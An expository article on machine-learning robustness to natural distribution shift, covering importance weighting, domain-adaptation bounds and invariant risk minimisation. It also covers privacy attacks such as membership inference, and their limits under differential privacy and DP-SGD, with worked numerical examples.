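# Robustness of Machine-Learning Models to Natural Distribution Shift and to Privacy Attacks

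## What distribution shift and privacy attacks are

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, called weights, which a training algorithm fits to a set of example records. Distribution shift is a difference between these training records and the data the model processes in use. A privacy attack is an attempt to learn something about the training records from the model. The tests that developers normally run on a model don't measure its robustness to either.

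### The assumption behind a test score

Developers usually divide their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The split relies on the assumption that training and test records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from one distribution, a single source that yields each kind of record with a fixed probability.

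Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that minimise average loss on the training set, where loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Training loss therefore makes the model look better than it is, because the algorithm chose the weights to suit those records. Held-out records had no part in that choice. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that measuring a finished model's error on them is just estimating a mean. With 10,000 test records and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points.

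That precision applies only to in-distribution accuracy, the accuracy on fresh data from the training source. It gives no information about out-of-distribution accuracy, the accuracy on data from another source. The textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and a test on a random split of the data would have confirmed this. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. These differences were spurious features, cues that predict the label only in some settings, and would have been little help among real patients.

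The estimate also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting their models after looking at the same test set. This concern is reasonable in principle, but *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) found no evidence of the problem on SQuAD, a heavily used reading-comprehension test. A change of data source is the more common problem. Stanford AI Lab's examples are a diagnostic model that moves from a few hospitals to many and an animal-recognition model that moves to new camera traps.

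### Kinds of shift

P(x, y) is the probability that input x and label y occur together. It equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y), and shifts are usually named for the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Pedestrians look darker in the night images, but their correct label is still "pedestrian".

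Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. During a flu outbreak, more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. The best diagnosis for a given cough changes because flu is now the more likely cause.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the right word for the same drink depends on the region.

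*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats the data as a mixture of domains such as hospitals or regions. Each domain d has a distribution P_d and a weight q_d, so the training distribution is the sum of q_d P_d over all domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the weights differ. The usual aim is to do well on the group where the model performs worst. One of its models, which classifies land use from satellite images, reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If no test domain occurs in training, as when a model is tested on data from a new hospital, the problem is called domain generalization.

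Real changes seldom fit one definition. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and different diagnostic habits. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate or label shift is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that includes both. Some assumption about the shift is still unavoidable. If every "cat" label became "dog" and the pictures stayed the same, no unlabelled data could reveal the change. Not every shift makes a model much less accurate, and Koh and colleagues excluded several further datasets because accuracy hardly fell on them.

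A natural shift is one that nobody engineered to cause errors. This excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make the model fail. Spam is a borderline case because spammers write their messages to get past the filter, yet Dive into Deep Learning lists new kinds of spam alongside ordinary drift, such as a shop that keeps recommending Santa hats after Christmas. Artificial noise and recoloured digits form a separate category. Researchers add them to study one change at a time, and Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to such changes may not carry over to real ones.

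### Membership inference as a game

In the most basic privacy attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. This information alone can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain infection, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they had the infection. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

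1. The challenger draws a training set from a distribution and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Heads, it picks a record from the training set (a member). Tails, it draws a fresh record from the same distribution (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label, queries the model, and may draw more data from the distribution.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

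A simple attack classifies a record as a member of the training set when the model's loss on it is low, since training lowers the loss on members. Other attacks train reference models, also called shadow models, with and without the record to measure how membership changes the output.

Random guessing is right half the time, so researchers often report the attacker's advantage, which is twice the probability of a correct guess minus one. It runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. The advantage can be misleading when the rules bar the challenger from using a training record as a non-member, as the game above does. *SoK*, a survey of privacy games by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), describes a distribution in which half of all draws give the same record. That record is almost certain to be in the training set, so it almost never appears as a non-member. An attacker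 who answers "member" whenever it appears, and "non-member" otherwise, gets an advantage of about one half without looking at the model.

### Other attacks, and what the attacker can see

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and uses the model to infer the rest, such as a diagnosis. Model inversion recovers what is typical of a class, such as a representative image, rather than any one record. In reconstruction, the attacker uses the model to recover a whole training record, and in some versions already knows every other record. Extraction gets a generative model to reproduce training records. This requires memorization, which means that the model has stored a specific record in its weights.

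Definitions of these attacks vary, most of all for model inversion. The definition above follows *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Salem and colleagues instead use the term for inferring the attributes of someone drawn from the whole population, whether or not that person was in the training set. They leave open whether a successful inference violates privacy, since the model may only have learned a fact about people in general. Model extraction is the theft of the model rather than its data.

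How much an attacker can do depends partly on their access to the model. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the model's chosen answer, as with some spam filters. Many online services also return a probability for each answer, which shows how confident the model was. Both are forms of black-box access. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, as when the model runs on a phone they can inspect. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, Wu and Cao (2025) use a broader definition of white-box access than usual. It includes the full training set, which, as they recognise, leaves no membership to infer. They also criticise some studies described as black-box for giving the attacker part of the training data, so it is worth checking whether claims about what "an outsider" can learn assume such access.

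### Measuring an attack

Most membership inference attacks give each record a score and label every record above some threshold as a member of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly.

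Carlini and colleagues object to judging privacy by such averages, and they compare two attacks to show why. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everyone, so the two have the same average accuracy. Attack B is useless, but attack A would expose a thousand patients with certainty in a database of a million. The AUC doesn't reveal this danger either. If attack A picks out 0.1% of members and ranks everyone else at random, its AUC is 50.05% (the paper's figure of about 51% is too high).

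An attack can also have a respectable average accuracy without reliably identifying any members of the training set. On an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the simple loss attack guessed correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its success came from identifying non-members, which had high loss. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, where the loss attack's true-positive rate was zero.

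The measured risk also depends on how the records are chosen. Choosing them at random gives the average person's risk, which can be far below an outlier's. Salem and colleagues explain that finding the worst case requires letting the attacker choose the record.

### Why the two subjects belong together

Models usually perform better on their training data than on unseen data, a difference known as the generalization gap. Researchers who study distribution shift measure how much performance falls on unseen data, especially data from a new source. In membership inference, an attacker looks for the difference in the model's behaviour on a single record to infer whether that record was in the training data. In both cases, a difference in behaviour between seen and unseen data may arise because the model memorized its training data or because the two datasets differ.

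*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every training document, and no other document, starts with the phrase "The quick, brown fox jumps". An attacker can then identify members almost perfectly by reading the documents, without access to the model, even if the model remembers nothing. The blood-test company made the same mistake with its students and patients. A blind baseline, which is a classifier that guesses membership from the record alone, can detect this mistake.

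Both fields also correct for distribution shift by using a classifier to reweight data. For covariate shift, *Dive into Deep Learning* trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test data. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, train a classifier to tell members from non-members and reweight the non-members to resemble the members. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. An attack reached an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but only about 0.6 when they were unused Biden titles, so most of the apparent leak was a difference between administrations. Reweighting the Trump titles brought the AUC close to 0.6.

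Testing has also borrowed ideas from privacy research. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how to protect a test set from overuse by letting analysts query it only through a differentially private algorithm, whose results barely depend on any single record.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these questions comes from mathematical theory, experiments where researchers control the training, studies of released and deployed models, and court and regulatory records. For privacy attacks, what the evidence can show depends heavily on who chose the model's training records. Even and colleagues treat evaluating these attacks as a causal problem, like testing a drug. Inclusion in the training set is the treatment, the attack's score is the outcome, and memorization is the effect of inclusion on the score. A single model can't give a record's score both with and without that record in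 training, so the evaluator has to estimate the effect over many records.

In a multi-run evaluation, the evaluator flips a coin to decide whether to include a record in the training data, trains a model, notes the score, and repeats the process with a new record and a new model. This randomised trial gives the cleanest answer, but it can take hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

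A one-run evaluation trains a single model and flips a separate coin for each of many records to decide whether to include it in training. Assignment is still random, but the records affect one another, because including one changes the model that scores all the others. Vaccine trials have the same difficulty when vaccinated people protect their neighbours. Even and colleagues prove that, for attacks based on loss, the estimates remain reliable if no single record can change the trained model's losses by much. This condition holds for some simpler kinds of training but is harder to guarantee for deep networks.

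A zero-run evaluation tests a finished model without retraining it. The evaluator compares records that were probably in the training set, such as old Wikipedia articles, with records that could not have been, such as articles written after the model's release. This is an observational study, and old and new articles differ in topic and style regardless of what the model has memorized. Reweighting can help, but only if the classifier used to compute the weights captures the relevant differences and the two sets contain similar records. A zero-run evaluation is often the only option for outsiders, who can neither retrain a commercial model nor see its training data.

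## What theory says about error under distribution shift

Much of the theory of distribution shift concerns the assumptions under which a developer can predict a model's error on one data source from its performance on another. The easiest assumption to work with is covariate shift, which means that only the distribution of inputs changes.

### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer tests an image classifier on pictures from the same source as its training data, where 90% of pictures show day scenes and 10% show night scenes. The classifier gets 2% of the day pictures and 20% of the night pictures wrong, so its overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If customers take half their pictures at night, the error rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

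Importance weighting recovers the 11% from the original test pictures. It multiplies the loss on each record by

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

where the source is the domain that supplied the training data and the target is the domain where the model will be used. Day pictures get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and night pictures get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%. The weights cancel the source frequencies and put the target frequencies in their place. This relies on covariate shift, since night pictures have to be as hard for the model in one domain as in the other.

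Developers seldom know the source and target densities, so they estimate the weights with a classifier that tells the two domains apart. Given equal numbers of source and target inputs, an ideal classifier would assign a night picture a 5/6 probability of coming from the target. The picture's weight is the corresponding odds, 5 to 1, or 5.

The same weights can go into the training loss. Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, given enough data, the density ratio is the best weight when the model can't represent the true relation between input and label. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on where along the curve the inputs fall. Weighting is unnecessary when the model can represent the true relation. For linear regression, Tian (2024) shows in the course slides *Lecture 3* that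 the avoidable error of ordinary training on the target domain, as on the source domain, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training records.

Weighting fails if some target inputs never occur in the source. With no night pictures in the test set, day pictures get a weight of 0.5 and the weighted error is 1%, or 2% if the developer rescales the weights to average one. The true error is still 11%. No choice of weights can fix this, because the test set contains no information about how the model handles night pictures.

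Rare inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. If night pictures make up 1% of the source, each gets a weight of 50. A test set of 1,000 pictures then has about ten night pictures, and each mistake on one adds 5 percentage points to the estimated error. With two such mistakes the estimate is the correct 11%, but with one it is 6% and with three it is 16%.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that learning guarantees hold even when the weights have no upper limit, as long as the average squared weight is bounded. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by that average to get an effective sample size. If 10% of the training pictures show night scenes, the average squared weight is 2.8, so 1,000 records give an effective sample size of about 360. If only 1% do, the average is 25 and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

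### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume that the labels follow the same rule in both domains. They proved that every classifier h in a class H, such as all networks of a given design, satisfies

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Two classifiers may disagree on a larger share of inputs in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest such gap for any pair in H. Total variation, a more familiar measure, compares the domains on every possible set of inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues avoided it because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that no classifier in H could detect.

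The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate changes by at most ½d between target and source. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus that of h*. The source and target errors of h* sum to λ, which gives the bound.

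A developer can estimate the first two terms without target labels. Estimating source error requires only labelled source data. To estimate the divergence, the developer trains a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence. This is an approximation because finding the best possible classifier is usually computationally intractable. Estimating λ requires target labels.

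The bound can be very loose. In the camera example, night pictures make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so ½d is 0.4 if some pair of classifiers in H disagrees on exactly those pictures. The bound on the target error is then 43.8% plus λ, but the actual error is 11%. Estimating d from samples adds a term that grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100, a million unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 22 percentage points. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

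Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analysed the case where some labelled target data is available and training minimises α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). The developer can therefore rely on plentiful source data when the domains are close, but a higher α is safer when they are far apart.

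### When matching the domains backfires

The bound suggests a way to train without target labels. A network learns an internal representation in which source and target inputs look alike, which removes the divergence, and a classifier trained on that representation keeps the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) showed that this method can produce high target error even when a single classifier on the original inputs would do well on both domains.

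In their example the inputs are numbers. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below it. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above it. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, but every point then has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 100%. The transformation removed the divergence but raised λ, which the developer can't see, from 0 to 1.

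Matching also does harm when class frequencies differ. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients have flu. If the representation looks identical in both domains, the classifier must predict flu equally often in both, so its two error rates sum to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind, although in this case it is weaker than the 40 points calculated here. In their digit-recognition experiments, target accuracy fell after an early peak while source accuracy kept rising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that the domain an input comes from can carry information about its label. In this example, a patient from the target hospital is more likely to have flu.

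### What no algorithm can do

A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for domain adaptation to succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition, whatever algorithm is used, if the algorithm receives only labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Their examples use threshold classifiers, which output 1 for every number below a cut-off and 0 for the rest. To show that λ matters, they place the source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny step, all with label 0, and the target inputs at even multiples, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both domains, so none has two labels. The divergence is tiny because any interval contains nearly the same share of each domain. Yet the best threshold for the source gets almost every target input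 wrong. The algorithm could not have detected this, since it would have received the same data if the target labels had all been 0.

The divergence matters even when λ is small. In another example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source, and so it predicts 0 for every target input. Importance weighting uses only the source points above 0.9 and predicts 1. If the target labels are 1, weighting is always right and ordinary training always wrong, and the reverse holds if they are 0. The second case violates the covariate-shift assumption, but the formal proof restores it by interleaving source and target points as before. For any algorithm, some labelling of the target then gives it an error of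 at least 50% at least half the time.

Real images resemble the interleaved points in that two cameras almost never produce the same picture pixel for pixel. Covariate shift only constrains the labels of identical inputs, so it is of little use for new pictures without the further assumption that similar pictures tend to have the same label. More data helps only to a limited extent. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the necessary sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about the two domains. They also found settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, which is often much cheaper to collect.

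### Invariant risk minimisation

Developers often have no target data when they train a model, but they may have data from several sources. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed using the differences between those sources to find stable features. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason to distrust it. A developer who shuffles the two sets together can no longer detect this variation.

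Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources apart as separate environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w on top of it that minimise the total error across environments, subject to a constraint: w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment individually. For common losses this means that the average label for a given value of Φ(x) is the same everywhere. The constraint is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version minimises

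Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + κ · ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, κ sets the strength of the penalty, and the gradient is taken with respect to a dummy multiplier w at w = 1. If scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero and the model pays a penalty.

The argument for IRM is causal. Take a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. Let X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from both variables is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. The best prediction from the cause alone is X₁ in both. If an intervention later sets X₂ to a million, the rules that use X₂ make enormous errors, while the causal rule still works. Matching the distribution of features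 across environments would not find the causal rule, because the distribution of X₁ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a predictor is invariant across all permitted interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and that such a predictor has the lowest worst-case error. Permitted interventions may change anything except the average response of Y to its causes, and the noise in Y must stay within a finite range.

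A developer sees only a few of the environments a model may face. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. With 100 input dimensions and a representation of rank 10, their condition requires about 100 training environments. They found no equivalent proof for nonlinear models, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

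Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when invariant risk minimization (IRM) fails. Their model assumes unlimited data from each training environment. Each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it selects a solution that relies on environmental features.

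An example with two environmental features shows why. Suppose that, for records with label 1, the features average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, with the signs reversed for label −1 and equal noise throughout. Each feature's link to the label varies, but their sum averages 4 in both environments, so it passes the test for invariance. The sum also helps prediction, so training favors using it. In a new environment where the averages are −2 and −2, the sum averages −4 and points to the wrong label. If the training data had included that environment, no combination of the two features would have passed. Real images may have thousands of environmental features, and few developers have data from that many environments.

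The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a representation that outputs only the invariant features for inputs near the training environments, and all features elsewhere. On training data it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor, and its IRM penalty is exponentially small in the number of environmental features. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs, and its error can exceed 97% if the environmental correlations are strongly reversed. Several later variants of IRM have the same flaw. If the training environments cover the possibilities well enough to rule this out, ordinary training should do about as well as IRM.

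This proves that a bad solution exists and that the objective doesn't rule it out, but not that training a real network would lead to that solution.

### Shifts that the text does not reveal

Weighting and invariance both depend on the information available to the model. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, consider shifts in variables that a language model can't observe. Some, such as who wrote or labelled a text, are outside the text. Others are in the text but are lost when the model converts it into a numerical representation. If these variables differ between source and target and also affect the loss, reweighting on that representation gives a biased estimate of target performance.

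Lin and colleagues bound the size of this bias by ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν. A developer can estimate the last two factors from the data. σ measures how badly the observed representation predicts the loss, and ν² is the average squared importance weight. The other three factors depend on the missing variables. C_Y measures how much those variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely the two effects are correlated. Suppose the reweighted error estimate is 20%, with σ at 0.4 and ν² at 2.8, as in the camera example. If the product of the three unknown factors is 0.1, the true error could be nearly 27%.

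The developer has to choose that product, for instance by hiding some known features and measuring how much worse the estimate gets. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. The model did worse on the altered problems than a standard adjustment for observed shift predicted, and the gap was larger when the alterations changed a problem's underlying logic than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers. The worst-case bound could match the true result, but the researchers used the target labels to find the value that made it match, so this wasn't an independent prediction.

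Lin and colleagues also expected GPT-4.1 to have trained on the original problems, so membership in the training set could be one of the omitted variables, and part of the apparent shift could be memorization. The bound can't isolate that part, and it also assumes that every kind of target record has some chance of occurring in the source. This assumption fails if all the original problems were in the training set and none of the altered ones were.

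The bound can also serve as a training objective. On sentences rated for emotional tone, where the source and target differed in the tone the writer intended, target performance was best when the assumed product was about 0.8. On hate-speech data from two social media sites, the best value was about 0.06. Larger values, which make training more cautious, eventually made performance worse in both cases.

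### What is left to experiment

No algorithm can guarantee low error in a new domain without an assumption about how that domain relates to the old ones. But the impossibility proofs concern the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the labels last, and real shifts between hospitals or cameras may be much less harmful. Only experiments with labelled data from the new domain can show how small λ is for real pairs of domains and whether training settles on the bad solutions that IRM permits.

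## What theory says about privacy leakage and how to bound it

Some training algorithms guarantee differential privacy (DP) for any training data and against any attacker. They do this by adding enough random noise to hide the effect of any one record. By contrast, no algorithm can guarantee low error after an arbitrary distribution shift.

### The definition of differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains a single extra record. In the definition used by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

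Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A training algorithm's output is the trained model. If δ is 0, adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, the model could not depend on its training data.

The δ allows for rare failures, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be smaller than one over the number of records. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would publish about ten records.

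### The limit on any membership attack

An attacker who tests whether a record was in the training set must decide which models to answer "member" for. Let S be the set of those models. If the record was in the training set, the probability that the model falls in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the same probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

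TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the attacker chose S, so the limit holds even if the attacker has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and every other training record.

Applying the definition to the models outside S, with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit: 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every membership inference attack on every pair of neighbours obeys both inequalities.

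The table gives the largest share of members that any attack could find, leaving out δ.

| ε | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 30% |

At an ε of 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members. At an ε of 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the guarantee barely limits the share of members an attack can identify unless the attack's false-positive rate is below about 0.03%.

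When δ is 0, no result can multiply the odds of membership by more than the same factor, e^ε. At an ε of 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure that a record is a member. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, a positive result raises the probability from 1% to at most 2.7%.

### Training with DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

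A developer could train normally and add noise to the finished weights, but would need to know how far one record can move them. Abadi and colleagues point out that no tight limit is generally available, and that noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, instead limits each example's influence at every step:

1. **Sample a batch.** Include each of the N training examples independently with probability q, so that the batch has L = qN examples on average.
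2. **Compute a gradient for each example** in the batch separately.
3. **Clip.** If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. **Sum the clipped gradients and add noise.** The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σC.
5. **Update.** Divide the noisy sum by L and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
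6. **Account for the privacy spent**, and repeat.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by a vector of length at most C. With C at 1, a mislabelled photo whose gradient has length 50 has no more influence than a photo whose gradient has length 1. The noise is proportional to C, so it can hide the largest possible contribution. Developers who clip gradients for other reasons usually clip the batch average, which doesn't limit any single example's contribution to it.

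### Adding up the privacy loss

Each step reveals a little more about the training data. Under the simplest rule, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private, so 10,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 would have a total ε of 100. This is too pessimistic because the noise makes some steps look as if the record is present and others as if it is absent, and much of this evidence cancels out. An older theorem that Kairouz and colleagues quote reduces the total ε to about 5.8 but adds 10⁻⁵ to the total δ. They then found the best possible bound when only each step's ε and δ are known.

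More is known about DP-SGD because its noise is Gaussian and each batch is a random sample. Abadi and colleagues use both facts in their moments accountant. It tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability with the record to its probability without it. The loss varies with the noise, so for each step and a range of values λ, the accountant computes a worst-case bound on the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × loss). Summing these bounds over the steps gives α(λ), and for a given ε, δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

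In one example, each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training takes 10,000 steps. For this same training run, the older theorem gives an ε of 9.34, and the moments accountant proves a tighter bound of 1.26. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an ε of 1.26 limits the attacker to identifying about 3.5% of members, while an ε of 9.34 gives almost no guarantee of protection. In the formula that Abadi and colleagues derive, halving ε requires twice as much noise, and so does running four times as many steps at the same ε.

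Even a good ε can make an algorithm look less private than it is. A DP-SGD run satisfies the definition of differential privacy for a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, but developers usually report only one. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines an image classifier for which the full curve limits an attack's true-positive rate to 61% at a false-positive rate of 10%. At the same false-positive rate, the single pair with an ε of about 7.5 and a δ of 10⁻⁵ gives a limit of 99.95%.

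Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting a different number, μ. A guarantee of μ means that detecting a record is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. The limit on attacks becomes TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the image classifier, μ is about 1.56, so an attack with a 1% false-positive rate could find at most about 22% of members. They also warn against comparing ε values computed at different δ, because an algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

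Standard proofs for DP-SGD also assume that the attacker sees the model after every step, although developers often release only the last one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the true leakage could therefore be smaller than the proven limit, but that audits have come close to the limit even when the attacker sees only the final model. They also report that no other algorithm has yet achieved a better trade-off between proven privacy and accuracy.

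### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as one record. Abadi and colleagues counted each image with its label as one record. For a language model, a record could be a fixed-length passage, a whole document, or everything one person wrote.

Suppose a person contributed ten photos to a model with an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁵ per photo. The general rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of records, so the person's ε is 10. The δ grows even faster, to about 0.8. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can detect at most 2.7% of single photos but may be able to detect nearly everyone who contributed ten.

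A developer can protect people directly by treating all of one person's data as a single record and clipping that person's total contribution at each training step. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) credits McMahan and colleagues with showing that this is feasible, with an acceptable loss of accuracy, in federated learning, where users' devices train a shared model without sending their raw data.

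Under some definitions, two datasets are neighbours if they differ by replacing one record, instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so an ε of 1 under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only an ε of 2 for replacements. An ε is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the δ, the unit and the definition of neighbours.

### Overfitting is enough for leakage, but not necessary

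Most models have no differential privacy guarantee, but their generalization gap gives some indication of how much they leak. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved an exact relation between the gap and leakage for one simple attack. In their version of the membership game, the challenger draws non-members from the whole distribution, which can include records in the training set. This removes the distortion that Salem and colleagues described.

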